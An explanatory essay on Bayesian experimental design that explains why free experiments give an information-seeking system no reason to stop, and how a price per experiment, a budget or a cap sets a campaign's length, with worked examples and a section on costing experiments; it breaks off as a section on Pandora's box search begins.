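# How the Price of an Experiment Controls the Length of Automated Research Campaigns

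## Why free experiments give no reason to stop

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics that treats choosing an experiment as a decision under uncertainty. The experimenter starts with several theories and a probability for each, works out what each available experiment would probably show if each theory were true, and runs the one expected to distinguish best between the theories. In the sequential form, the experimenter repeats this after every result. A campaign is a sequence of such experiments on one question, each chosen using the results so far. Statisticians use the method in clinical trials, materials discovery and environmental monitoring. Because every step is a calculation, a computer connected to the right equipment can run a whole campaign alone.

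Researchers have worked far more on choosing the next experiment than on deciding when to stop. Cheng and Huan observe in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) that most formulations either fix the number of experiments before any data come in or continue until an outside budget or rule stops them. The gap has a mathematical cause. A system that picks experiments for the information they yield almost never runs out of informative ones, so if experiments are free, it almost always has another worth running. Something else must therefore end the campaign, either a price that the stopping rule subtracts for each experiment or a budget or cap on the total.

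### A system that experiments for information

Take a system with a finite list of theories. It keeps a probability $p(t)$ for each theory $t$, and for each experiment $e$ it has a prediction $p(y \mid t, e)$, the probability of seeing outcome $y$ if $t$ is true. When an outcome arrives, the system applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(t \mid y, e) = \frac{p(y \mid t, e)\, p(t)}{p(y \mid e)}$$

The denominator is the probability the system gives to $y$, averaged over the theories. A theory's probability rises if the theory gave $y$ a higher probability than this average, and falls if it gave a lower one. The theories' probabilities before the outcome are the prior, and those after it are the posterior.

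To measure how much it learns from an experiment, the system needs a measure of its uncertainty about which theory is correct. The usual one is Shannon's entropy, $H = -\sum_t p(t) \ln p(t)$. Entropy is zero when one theory has probability 1 and largest when all theories are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and two equally likely theories have an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats.

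The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, where the average runs over the outcomes the system predicts:

$$EIG(e) = H(\text{prior}) - \sum_y p(y \mid e)\, H(\text{posterior after } y)$$

The measure comes from Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Lindley derived it from Shannon's work and meant it for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. In information theory, it is called the mutual information between the theory and the outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also compute it as the unpredictability of the outcome minus the unpredictability that would remain if one knew the true theory. This second form is often easier to calculate. It also shows why pure noise provides no information, because knowing the true theory doesn't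 make a fair coin toss any more predictable.

### Why the expected gain is never negative

A single result can easily leave the system more uncertain than before. What cannot happen is that the system expects this on average. The argument goes like this:

- The average of the possible posteriors is the prior. Multiply each posterior $p(t \mid y, e)$ by the probability of its outcome and add up. By Bayes' rule the sum is $\sum_y p(y \mid t, e)\, p(t)$, and since the outcome probabilities under any one theory add to 1, this is just $p(t)$.
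- Entropy is strictly concave. If you blend two different sets of probabilities, the blend has more entropy than the average of the two entropies. (The function $-x \ln x$ has second derivative $-1/x$, which is negative everywhere it matters.)
- The prior is a blend of the posteriors, so its entropy is at least the average of theirs. The difference between the two is the expected information gain, which therefore cannot fall below zero.

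The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses the first step to give practical advice. No plan lets you legitimately expect to end up more confident in a given claim than you are now. The other two steps show that you can still expect to end up better informed.

Because the concavity is strict, the expected gain is zero only when no possible outcome would change the theories' probabilities. That happens when every theory still in play assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. An experiment whose outcome depends even slightly on which theory is true therefore has a positive expected gain, however poor the experiment is and however many have already run.

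### A test that is right 70% of the time

Suppose two theories, A and B, are equally likely at the start, and a repeatable test indicates the true one 70% of the time. Before the first test, the system gives each outcome a 50% chance, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.693 nats. If the system knew which theory was true, the outcome would still be split 70/30, with an entropy of 0.611 nats. The expected information gain from the test is the difference, about 0.082 nats.

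What the next test is worth depends only on how far one theory is ahead, counting results for it minus results against it.

| Lead of the favoured theory | Its probability | Expected gain of the next test (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.0048 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.00007 |

The decline isn't steady along any one history. If the first test favours A and the second favours B, the system returns to even odds, the second result has raised its entropy by 0.082 nats, and the third test is worth as much as the first was. Averaged over histories, the gain is 0.082 nats for the first test, 0.069 for the second and 0.060 for the third. The total over all tests cannot exceed the initial uncertainty of 0.693 nats, so these averages must shrink towards zero, but they never reach it. With a lead of ten, the odds are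 nearly 4,800 to 1 and most people would have stopped long before, but a rule that continues while the expected gain exceeds a price of zero still requires another test.

### Free evidence and decisions

Plenty of experiments serve a decision, and one might hope that a system built around a decision would know when it had enough. For such a system the natural measure is the value of information: how much better it expects to do by seeing the outcome first and choosing afterwards. If act $a$ has utility $u(a,t)$ when theory $t$ is true, then

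$$VOI(e) = \sum_y p(y \mid e) \max_a \sum_t p(t \mid y, e)\, u(a,t) \;-\; \max_a \sum_t p(t)\, u(a,t)$$

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the theory of the value of information for statistical sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published the result now named after him, that the value of a free observation is never negative.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, retold in Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). If a probability is simply a relation between a claim and some body of evidence, then the chance that a horse called Eclipse wins, given only its jockey, is as correct as the chance given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why anyone should base a bet on the second figure. Good answered that the better-informed bettor expects to do at least as well. Frank Ramsey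 had already written down the idea in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, as Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge*. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

The proof splits the expected utility of each act into shares, one for each possible outcome of the experiment. An agent who chooses now must pick one act and gets the sum of that act's shares. An agent who looks first can pick the act with the largest share for each outcome. This agent could still pick the same act whatever the outcome, so looking first cannot lower expected utility. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy: a government that can set the best regime for each state separately collects at least as much as one that must apply a single regime everywhere.

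So free evidence never hurts a decision, just as it never lowers expected information. But the two results differ in one respect that matters a great deal for stopping. Go back to the 70% test and suppose the system must eventually declare for A or B, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Without a test it expects 0.5, and with one test 0.7, so the first test is worth 0.2. Say that test favoured A, and exactly one more is on offer. If the second test also favours A, the system declares A. If it favours B, the odds are even again and A is still as good a choice as B. No outcome calls for a different declaration, so the second test is worth exactly zero to the decision, while its expected information gain is a healthy 0.069 nats. (Torsell gives the condition for zero value as the set of best acts being the same after every outcome. That is slightly too strict, as this case shows: it is enough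 that one act is best, or tied for best, every time.)

In Skyrms's paper, the expected utility of each act is a straight line when plotted against the probability of A. The expected utility of choosing the best act is the upper edge of these lines, which is made of straight pieces with kinks where the best act changes. If all the possible posteriors lie on one straight piece, averaging over them gains nothing. Entropy, by contrast, is curved everywhere, so any movement of the probabilities counts as a gain.

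When the value of a free experiment is exactly zero, running it and skipping it have the same expected utility. Ahmed and Salow note that Good's proof shows only that an irrelevant free observation is permissible. Whether the campaign continues therefore depends on how the system handles ties, which its programmer may never have considered. A system keeps testing if its rule is to continue unless the value is negative, but stops if its rule requires a positive value. Cheng and Huan's rule stops at a tie, because it ends the campaign when the reward for stopping is at least as large as the value of continuing. Any price above zero, however small, also breaks the tie in favor of stopping.

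In the example, two further tests would have had some value, because two results for B would overturn the verdict. The best guess after three tests is right 78.4% of the time, against 70% after one. With unlimited free tests, a long enough run of contrary results can always reverse the verdict, so continuing has some value unless one act is best under every surviving theory. With a limited number of tests, the value is also zero when too few remain to change the answer, as with a lead of five and five tests left.

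### Where Good's theorem needs more than a zero price

Good's conclusion rests on assumptions that have nothing to do with money. Skyrms sets several of them out, with some relish.

The experiment must leave the world and the available acts as they were. Skyrms's counterexample is a film routine in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked at the last moment whether he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check. The laboratory equivalent is an assay that uses up the last of a sample. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* makes the corresponding assumption that the truth about the evidence does not change what an act is worth in a given state. A test that breaks this assumption can have negative value even when it is priced at zero, and it is sensible to conclude that the price is wrong.

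The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Someone who expects a brain parasite to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes is better off not looking. The agent must also evaluate acts as Savage does, using probabilities of states that don't depend on the act. The theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what choosing it indicates about the world. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if she expected you to take just that box and leave a visible \$1,000 behind. An evidential theorist would decline a free peek into the opaque box, because she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

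Ahmed and Salow challenge a less obvious premise, that the possible observations divide the possibilities into non-overlapping cells. In their example, an unmarked dial has sixty positions, and you can read it only to within one position either way. You may bet that the hand is on an odd number or that it is on an even number, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays \$1 if it wins. Without looking, you buy neither. If the hand is at 53 and you glance at it, you can narrow its position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the even bet and lose. At every position, a glance leads you to buy the losing bet, so you do better not to look. The example depends on a contested account of inexact perception, as Ahmed and Salow grant. It also seems to matter less for a machine than for a person, because an instrument that logs a definite reading sorts the possibilities into non-overlapping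 cells even if the reading is sometimes wrong.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's theorem to uncertain evidence, which shifts your probabilities without making anything certain. But *Can free evidence be bad?* proves that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise probabilities, at least under the plausible decision theories for them.

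Expected information gain avoids most of these troubles because the system computes it entirely inside its own model, where the observations are well-behaved and the updating is perfect. The computed gain is never negative, even if the predictions $p(y \mid t, e)$ are wrong, but in that case it may have little to do with what the system would learn from the experiment.

### Agents that want only to know

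*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent with no teacher and no outside reward, whose only goal is to explore its world entirely. The paper places this agent halfway between Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, and AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward. A reward-seeking agent has to choose between exploring and using what it already knows to get reward, and at some point using what it knows usually becomes the better choice. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that knowledge-seeking agents don't face this trade-off and can devote themselves to exploration alone. They therefore lack the usual reason to end a campaign.

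There are two versions of the agent. The entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected surprise of its observations, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given them. The information-seeking agent maximises expected information gain. In a deterministic world these two quantities are the same, but in a noisy world the noise also produces surprise and distracts the entropy-seeking agent. With the 70% test, even after the system is almost certain that A is true, every further test still carries about 0.611 nats of expected surprise, while the expected information gain falls towards zero. If a designer used expected surprise to decide when to stop, no price below 0.611 nats would ever end the campaign.

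Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, built the information-seeking version for random environments. They prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, that it does not count noise as information, and that it avoids actions leading into inescapable traps. It avoids traps without any built-in aversion to them, because its only goal is to learn and a trap would cut its learning short.

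### What can end a campaign at a price of zero

The simplest case is a fixed horizon, a stopping point that someone chose. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the agent maximises the information it receives up to a final time step $m$, and Cheng and Huan's runs with free experiments stopped when they reached the maximum number of experiments. The definition of the knowledge-seeking agent also allows $m$ to depend on the current time. If $m$ is always a hundred steps ahead, the agent never reaches it.

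A campaign can also run out of relevant experiments. If every available test has the same outcome probabilities under all the surviving theories, the expected gain is exactly zero and the tie-break applies. This happens when two theories disagree only about something the equipment cannot measure, and the question of which one is right remains unresolved.

A test that never errs decides between A and B in one run and gains the full 0.693 nats, so a second test would add nothing. In theory, repeating a test that errs 30% of the time never produces certainty. In practice, a program that stores only the probability of the leading theory, in standard double-precision arithmetic, will round it to exactly 1 when that theory is forty-odd results ahead, which takes more than a hundred tests on average. The campaign then ends, but only because of the number format. A program that stored logarithms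 of the odds would continue past that point.

The remaining case is a test that requires no money but takes time. Ahmed and Salow state that a test is "free" in Good's theorem only if it also uses no time and forgoes no opportunity. Suppose each run of the 70% test takes a day, and the reward for declaring correctly is worth 1 today and shrinks by 2% a day. With a lead of five, the system assigns a probability of 98.6% to the leading answer, so declaring now is worth 0.986. Even if tomorrow's test were certain to reveal the truth, declaring tomorrow would be worth only 0.98. The system should therefore declare at once, provided it has been given the rate at which the reward shrinks.

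## How a price per experiment decides when to stop

When experiments have a positive price, the price of another one can exceed its benefit, which gives the system a reason to stop. Cheng and Huan (posted 2025, revised 2026) prove that the system should stop when the value of stopping now is at least the continuation value, which is the expected net benefit of going on. The continuation value accounts for all later experiments, their prices, and the later chances to stop. Running a fourth experiment, for example, doesn't commit the system to a fifth, because it can stop after seeing the fourth result.

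### Working backwards from the last experiment

Suppose the equipment allows at most $N$ experiments. Let $x$ stand for everything that matters after $k$ of them: the probabilities of the theories, plus any physical facts that affect later experiments, such as where a sensor now sits. Write $G(x,e)$ for the expected information gain of experiment $e$, $c$ for the price, and $V_k(x)$ for the net benefit still to come. After the last experiment nothing more can come, so $V_N = 0$. Before that,

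$$V_k(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \max_e \Big[G(x,e) - c + \sum_y p(y \mid x, e)\, V_{k+1}(x')\Big]\Big\}$$

where $x'$ is the new state after experiment $e$ gives outcome $y$. The zero is the value of stopping, since the system keeps the information it already has either way. The inner maximum is the continuation value for the best available experiment. If it isn't above zero, the system stops.

The proof also works backwards. Before the last possible experiment, the system can only stop or run it, and the rule picks the better option. Now suppose the rule is the best possible from experiment $k+1$ onwards. At experiment $k$, any other rule either stops and gets the value of stopping, or continues and gets at most the continuation value, because no rule does better later on. The rule gets the larger value, so it does at least as well as any other. Repeating this step back to the first experiment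 shows that the rule is best for the whole campaign. Cheng and Huan prove this for any fixed method of choosing experiments, good or bad.

They also show that the bookkeeping doesn't matter. The system can credit itself with information after each experiment, as above, or settle up once at the end with the total gain minus the total price, and it will stop at the same points. (They record costs as negative numbers, so a price of 0.5 appears in their paper as −0.5.)

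### A benchmark that can be worked by hand

The simplest test has one unknown number, $\theta$. An experiment returns $y = \theta\xi + \text{noise}$, where $\xi$ is a setting that the system chooses between 0.1 and 3. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the prior on $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A larger setting amplifies the signal without changing the noise, so the best setting is always 3.

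For normal distributions, precision (one divided by the variance) simply adds up. The system starts with a precision of 1/9, and each experiment at setting 3 adds 9. After $n$ experiments, the variance is therefore the original 9 divided by $1 + 81n$. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the total information gained is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 81n)$$

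| Experiments | Total gain (nats) | Gain from the latest one | Net of a price of 0.25 | Net of a price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.203 | 2.203 | 1.953 | 1.703 |
| 2 | 2.547 | 0.344 | 2.047 | 1.547 |
| 3 | 2.749 | 0.202 | 1.999 | 1.249 |
| 4 | 2.892 | 0.143 | 1.892 | 0.892 |

At a price of zero, the net benefit keeps rising, so the campaign runs to its limit. At a price of 0.25, the net benefit is largest after two experiments, and at 0.5 it is largest after one.

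The recursion gives the same answers. With a limit of four experiments and a price of 0.25 nats each, a fourth experiment would bring 0.143 nats, less than its price, so the system would stop after three and $V_3 = 0$. A third would bring 0.202 nats, also less than its price, and continuing after it would add nothing, so the system would stop after two as well. The second brings 0.344 nats, which is 0.094 more than its price, so the system continues after one. At the start, the value of the whole campaign is 2.203 − 0.25 + 0.094 = 2.047 nats, which matches the table.

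In this benchmark, the readings change the system's estimate of $\theta$ but not the variance after $n$ experiments. The stopping point is therefore known before the campaign begins, and a price of 0.25 has the same effect as a hard cap of two experiments. In most problems, the results affect how much remains to be learnt, so the same price produces campaigns of different lengths.

### How the length responds to the price

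Once $81n$ is much larger than 1, the total gain is close to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$ plus a constant, and its slope is $1/(2n)$. The campaign should stop where the slope has fallen to the price, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{2 \times \text{price}}$$

The $n$-th experiment adds roughly $1/(2n-1)$ nats, so the system should run it if that exceeds the price. The number of experiments to run is therefore $1/(2 \times \text{price})$, rounded to the nearest whole number. At a price of 0.1, the formula gives 5. The exact gains agree, since the fifth experiment adds 0.111 nats and the sixth 0.091. At 0.01 it gives 50, and the exact gains are 0.0101 nats for the fiftieth experiment and 0.0099 for the next. The approximation fails at high prices. The first experiment is so much more informative than the rest that the system should run exactly one at any price between 0.344 and 2.203, and none above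 2.203.

The number of experiments times the price per experiment is always about half a nat, so dividing the price by ten makes the campaign ten times longer and leaves the total price in nats unchanged. The extra experiments add about 1.15 nats of information and reduce the standard deviation of the estimate by a factor of about three, from 0.149 at a price of 0.1 to 0.047 at 0.01.

The quality of the instrument has little effect on the length of the campaign. With ten times as much noise, the total gain becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 0.81n)$, and at a price of 0.1 the campaign stops after four experiments instead of five. A poor instrument would need a longer campaign to reach a fixed accuracy, but a system that weighs gain against price accepts a less accurate answer. The number of unknowns matters much more. If each experiment measures $d$ independent quantities equally well, the total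 gain is $d$ times as large and the campaign about $d$ times as long.

A tenfold price cut can mean ten times as many experiments when the system is measuring a quantity, but only a handful more when it is choosing between theories from a short list. With two theories and the test that is right 70% of the time, the expected gain falls by a factor of about 7/3 each time the favoured theory's lead grows by one, once that lead is large. The price cut therefore lets the lead grow by about 2.7 more before the campaign stops. Since the true theory's lead grows by 0.4 per test on average, this adds about seven tests.

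### Why a fixed threshold does worse

A simpler rule, which is easy to program, stops a campaign when some statistic passes a fixed level, for instance when the leading theory reaches 95%. Cheng and Huan object that such rules compare the current state with a fixed criterion, when the decision should depend on what future experiments are worth.

The error can be large with the 70% test. Suppose two theories start at even odds and the system earns 1 for declaring the right one. To pass 95%, it needs a lead of four, which takes about nine tests on average whatever the price and makes it right 96.7% of the time. At a price of 0.1 per test, this leaves a net value of 0.03, compared with 0.5 for guessing without a test and 0.6 for declaring after a single test. At a price of 0.001, the same threshold stops too soon, because the best plan is to wait for a lead of seven, which takes about seventeen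 tests on average.

With two theories, a repeatable test, a constant price and no limit on the number of tests, the best rule is to stop when the odds between the theories reach a fixed threshold, as in the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The threshold has to be based on the price of a test. If the number of tests is limited, the best threshold also changes during the campaign, because near the end there may be too few tests left to overturn the leading theory. If no available experiment can separate the remaining theories, a system that stops only when one theory reaches 95% probability will never stop.

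Cheng and Huan tested simple threshold rules on the linear-Gaussian benchmark with free experiments, where running to the limit is optimal. The rules stopped early and earned less.

### Estimating the continuation value

The recursion takes a lot of computation. If a system can choose among ten experiments with ten possible outcomes each, it must consider a hundred branches for one experiment and a hundred million for four. Cheng and Huan therefore train two neural networks on simulated campaigns. One proposes the next experiment, and the other estimates the continuation value. The system stops when the value of stopping is at least the second network's estimate.

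On the linear-Gaussian benchmark, the trained system found the right stopping points at prices of 0 and 0.5 with a limit of three experiments. At 0.25 with a limit of four, it came close, but with the basic version of the training it often stopped too soon. This mistake was hard to correct because the table's values for stopping after one, two or three experiments (1.953, 2.047 and 1.999) are so close that the training has little difference to learn from.

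Cheng and Huan compared their method with a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that treats stopping as one more action to learn. Even when experiments were free, so that stopping early was never right, the algorithm did not reliably learn to continue. When to stop seems easier to learn through a direct comparison with the estimated value of continuing than as a separate action, although one benchmark is weak evidence for a general claim.

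Their next test drops the convenient normal distributions. The unknown $\theta$ lies somewhere between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and a reading is

$$y = \theta^3\xi^2 + \theta e^{-|0.2-\xi|} + \text{noise}$$

with a noise standard deviation of 0.03 and a setting $\xi$ between 0 and 1. Here the readings do affect how much remains to be learnt. With free experiments and a limit of three, the trained system ran close to the limit. At a price of 0.5 it stopped after about one experiment, and at 0.2 with a limit of five, after about two. The formula from the simpler benchmark gives 1 and 2.5 for those prices, so it carries over fairly well to another problem with one unknown quantity and an accurate instrument. The training curves at 0.2 fluctuated more, which Cheng and Huan put down to neighbouring stopping points having almost the same value.

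### A system that learns to stop too early

The hardest test is a search for a source of pollution somewhere in a square, where a current that strengthens with time carries the pollutant away. A mobile sensor can take up to four noisy readings at set times, and before each one the system chooses how far and in which direction to move it. An early move can therefore be worthwhile because it puts the sensor in a better position for later readings, even if the first reading there is uninformative.

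When readings were free, both versions of the system learnt to use all four. At a price of 0.5, the basic version stopped after about 2.4 readings on average, while a version with a modified training schedule took slightly more than 3 and earned a higher reward. Both had the same price and stopping rule, but the basic version stopped early because its estimate of the benefit of further readings was too low.

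The error reinforces itself. Early in training, the system chooses poor experiments that yield little information. The second network learns from them that continuing is worth little, so the rule cuts the simulated campaigns short. Training then never includes a well-placed third or fourth reading, so nothing corrects the low estimate.

The remedy is a form of curriculum learning, in which training starts with an easier version of the task. When the rule would stop a simulated campaign, the system stops it only with some probability and otherwise continues. That probability starts near zero, so early campaigns run almost to the limit and both networks learn from late experiments. It then rises along an S-shaped curve and stays above 0.999 for the final 30 rounds. After training, the system always follows the rule. In the pollution problem, a curve that rose too fast made training unstable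 and produced a worse result, while slower curves worked. On the linear-Gaussian benchmark, every schedule tested reached the optimum.

Cheng and Huan show two searches for the same source, each with a price of 0.5 per reading. The basic system took two readings and gained about 0.44 nats, for a net reward of −0.564. The other took three and gained 3.698 nats, for a net reward of 2.198. These are illustrations, and the average difference may well be smaller, but they show how a campaign's net reward can be negative until a late reading gains enough information to exceed the total price.

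At a price of 0.8, the two versions again settled on different lengths but earned similar rewards. At both prices, the trained systems did better than any rule that stops after a fixed number of readings, because the best time to stop depends on what the sensor has measured so far.

Cheng and Huan also tried replacing the flat price per reading with a price of three times the distance the sensor travelled. With this price, both versions took about 3.6 to 3.7 readings, and the system moved the sensor in short steps along a narrow path. A price that varies between experiments affects which experiments the system runs as well as how many.

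All these tests are simulations with limits of three to five experiments. They show that a campaign can be the wrong length even when the price is correct, if the system misjudges the future. It is an open question whether the same remedy works for campaigns of hundreds of experiments.

### Looking one step ahead

The least computationally demanding way to estimate the continuation value is to ignore most of it. A one-step rule does this by comparing the gain from the next experiment with its price and stopping if the price is higher. This loses nothing in the linear-Gaussian benchmark, because each experiment is certain to bring less than the one before. If the next experiment isn't worth its price, no later one will be either. Optimal stopping theory calls this the monotone case: if the one-step rule would stop at one stage, it would also stop at every later stage. The one-step rule is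 optimal for such problems.

Decisions between theories often fall outside that case. Suppose theory A has a probability of 0.8, each test is right 70% of the time, and the system earns 1 for declaring the right theory. One result against A would lower its probability only to 0.63, so the system would still declare A after any single test, and a one-step rule stops at any positive price.

Two results against A would lower its probability to 0.42, and the system should then declare B. This happens with probability 0.17, made up of 0.098 where B is true and the switch is right, and 0.072 where A is true and the switch is wrong. Being able to run a second test therefore raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.026, from 0.8 to 0.826.

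A forward-looking system would stop if the first test favoured A and run a second only if the first went against A, which happens in 38% of cases. It would run 1.38 tests on average, so the plan is worthwhile at any price below 0.026/1.38, or about 0.019 per test. If the system had to order both tests in advance, the highest acceptable price would fall to 0.013 per test, because it would lose the chance to stop after one.

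The highest acceptable price rises further if more tests are available, to about 0.030 with at most three and about 0.036 with no limit. With no limit, the system stops once results for A outnumber results against it by one, or once results against A outnumber results for it by four. Under the one-step rule, the highest acceptable price is zero in every case. A user of that rule might reasonably conclude that the system had rejected the tests as too expensive, when it had never calculated the value of running two.

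Measuring results in nats makes this problem milder. The first test in the example has an expected information gain of 0.053 nats, so a one-step rule based on information would run it at any lower price. But such a rule can still stop too soon. With the 70% test, even starting odds and a price of 0.05 nats, it stops when one theory leads by two results, because the next test has an expected gain of only 0.044 nats. A forward-looking system runs that test because there is a 36% chance that the result will cut the lead to one, and further tests would then be worth more than their price. When those later tests are included, continuing is worth at least 0.014 nats after subtracting the price of every test.

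A harder failure occurs when two experiments are useful only together. Suppose an instrument reads positive for theory A and negative for theory B, but there is a 50% chance that someone has wired it backwards. Measuring the sample alone doesn't favour either theory, and a calibration run alone reveals only the wiring. Together they identify the correct theory, a gain of 0.693 nats, so the pair is worth running at any price below 0.347 nats per experiment. But if the system counts only information about the theories, a one-step rule values each experiment at zero, and the system never runs either.

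### Why small amounts of information can be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found a general version of the 0.8 example in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). For a decision-maker who can buy any amount of information, they gave conditions under which the first small amount has a marginal value of zero. If a larger amount is worth something, the value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. By contrast, economists usually expect the first unit of a good to be worth the most.

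When there are finitely many sensible actions, information too weak to change which one is best is worthless, as Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* and Skyrms's straight lines also showed. Radner and Stiglitz's theorem covers smoother problems too, under two main conditions that Chade and Schlee (2001) restate in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. First, the probabilities of the signals must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero, so that signals are only slightly informative when that amount is small. Second, the best action must change continuously with the information, so that a small shift in belief leads to a small change in behaviour. Near the best action, small changes in behaviour barely affect the expected payoff, so the first bit of information is worth almost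 nothing.

The second condition fails when the decision-maker starts out undecided. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, two states are equally likely and every action is equally good beforehand. Even the slightest evidence then moves the choice all the way to one side, so the first small amount of information has a positive marginal value. Similarly, one 70% test is worth 0.2 at even odds but nothing by itself at a probability of 0.8. A one-step rule is therefore most likely to fail when the system already favours one option.

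Chade and Schlee also repeat Radner and Stiglitz's conclusion that the demand for information jumps as its price changes, and that nobody buys a very small quantity. Campaign length jumps in the same way. In the 0.8 example with unlimited tests, a forward-looking system runs no tests if the price is slightly above 0.0364 and an average of 2.75 tests if it is slightly below. Near that price, a change in the fourth decimal place can start or prevent a whole campaign.

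It is less clear how far the result applies to experiments that come in whole units. Chade and Schlee note that several economists have avoided the effect by measuring information by the number of observations with normally distributed errors. In those models the first observations are the most valuable, as in the linear-Gaussian benchmark. They also cite Moscarini and Smith's finding that the marginal value of observations eventually falls as their number grows, so demand behaves normally if the price is low enough. But they construct a problem with a simple quadratic payoff in which each extra observation is worth more than the last, however many there are. They think the effect needs strong conditions but is hard to rule out in a general model.

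De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, look for a condition that doesn't depend on what the decision-maker wants. They measure the initial rate at which signals become informative as the amount of information rises from zero. If that rate is zero, the first small amount of information has no value to anyone. If it is positive, a small amount has value for at least one decision.

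Whitmeyer argues that the effect depends on which experiments are available. He measures an experiment's size by how far it moves beliefs on average, such as by the drop in entropy. When the decision-maker can pick the most useful experiment of each size, the marginal value of information never increases with size, and it is always positive for the first small amount. When an adversary picks the least useful experiment of each size, the first small amount is worthless at almost every starting belief.

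The useful small experiments are those with a small chance of a large effect. Compare the 70% test with an assay that comes back blank 95% of the time and otherwise identifies the true theory with certainty. When A has a probability of 0.8, the assay's expected information gain is 0.025 nats, less than half that of the 70% test. But the assay has a 5% chance of raising the probability of a correct decision from 0.8 to 1, so a single run is worth 0.01. Under a one-step decision rule, the assay is worth running at any price below 0.01, while the more informative 70% test is not worth running at any price above zero.

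## Setting the price, the budget and the cap

The price was given in the examples so far. Someone who has to set it must turn invoices, machine hours and risks into a number in the same unit as the results. They first list these items for one more experiment, convert them to one unit, and choose the exchange rate λ between that unit and the results. They then decide between a price, a budget and a cap. Before starting the campaign, they calculate how long it will probably run.

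### What one more experiment costs

The list should include only the costs that another experiment adds. A robot that the laboratory already owns cost the same whether the campaign runs for five experiments or fifty, so its purchase price shouldn't affect when to stop. If another project is waiting for the robot, though, the time an experiment takes on it should count.

Suppose one run of an assay has these costs:

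| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Reagents and disposables | \$40 |
| Machine time | One hour, which another group would pay \$35 for | \$35 |
| Staff review | A quarter of an hour at \$60 an hour | \$15 |
| Delay | A quarter of a day, when an earlier answer is worth \$20 a day | \$5 |
| Hazard | A 1 in 10,000 chance of a spill costing \$50,000 | \$5 |

The actual cost is \$100. Delay and hazard are the easiest items to forget, because nobody sends an invoice for them.

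A laboratory that measures its own performance will already have some of these numbers. NC State describes proposed standard metrics for self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and robots run them. The metrics include time per experiment, materials used and how long the system can run without human help. For chemical synthesis, *Routescore* (2021) offers a protocol for costing routes that mix automated and manual steps.

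Costs can also change during a campaign. A new bottle of reagent adds its full price to the first experiment that needs it and almost nothing to the next. When running times are uncertain, *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the average cost, which can be well above the median. For example, if the natural logarithm of the running time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and half of all runs finish within an hour, the average run takes 1.65 hours.

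### Choosing λ from a stated exchange rate

The price of an experiment is λ times its actual cost. For a system that measures results in nats, λ is the number of nats that would justify spending one dollar. Few people know what a nat is worth to them, but they may know what they would pay for a more accurate answer. Halving the standard deviation of a normally distributed estimate always gains ln 2 nats, or about 0.693. A laboratory that would pay about \$1,400 to halve its error therefore values a nat at about \$2,000. λ is then 0.0005 nats per dollar, and the price of the \$100 assay is 0.05 nats. In the linear-Gaussian benchmark, a campaign at this price runs ten experiments and costs \$1,000.

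A constant λ implies that every halving of the error is worth the same. A laboratory that needs an answer to within 5% and has no use for more precision should value results by their effect on its decision rather than in nats.

Xie and colleagues give the example of someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to improve a classifier's test accuracy by 0.01, who should set λ to 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001 per second. They stress that λ in this setting is a constant fixed by whoever poses the problem, not a parameter for the user to tune.

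The right value of λ depends on the accuracy scale. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, then 0.01 is one percentage point. A λ of 0.00001 on that scale is equivalent to 0.001 when the software measures accuracy from 0 to 100, as it does in the paper's benchmark experiments. Entering 0.00001 on the 0-to-100 scale would make the price of every experiment a hundred times lower than intended.

### Pandora's box

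Many automated campaigns look for the best design, such as the recipe with the highest yield, rather than test theories. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model of how performance depends on the design and uses it to choose the next design to try. Xie and colleagues take their stopping rule for such campaigns from a problem that Weitzman solved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979).

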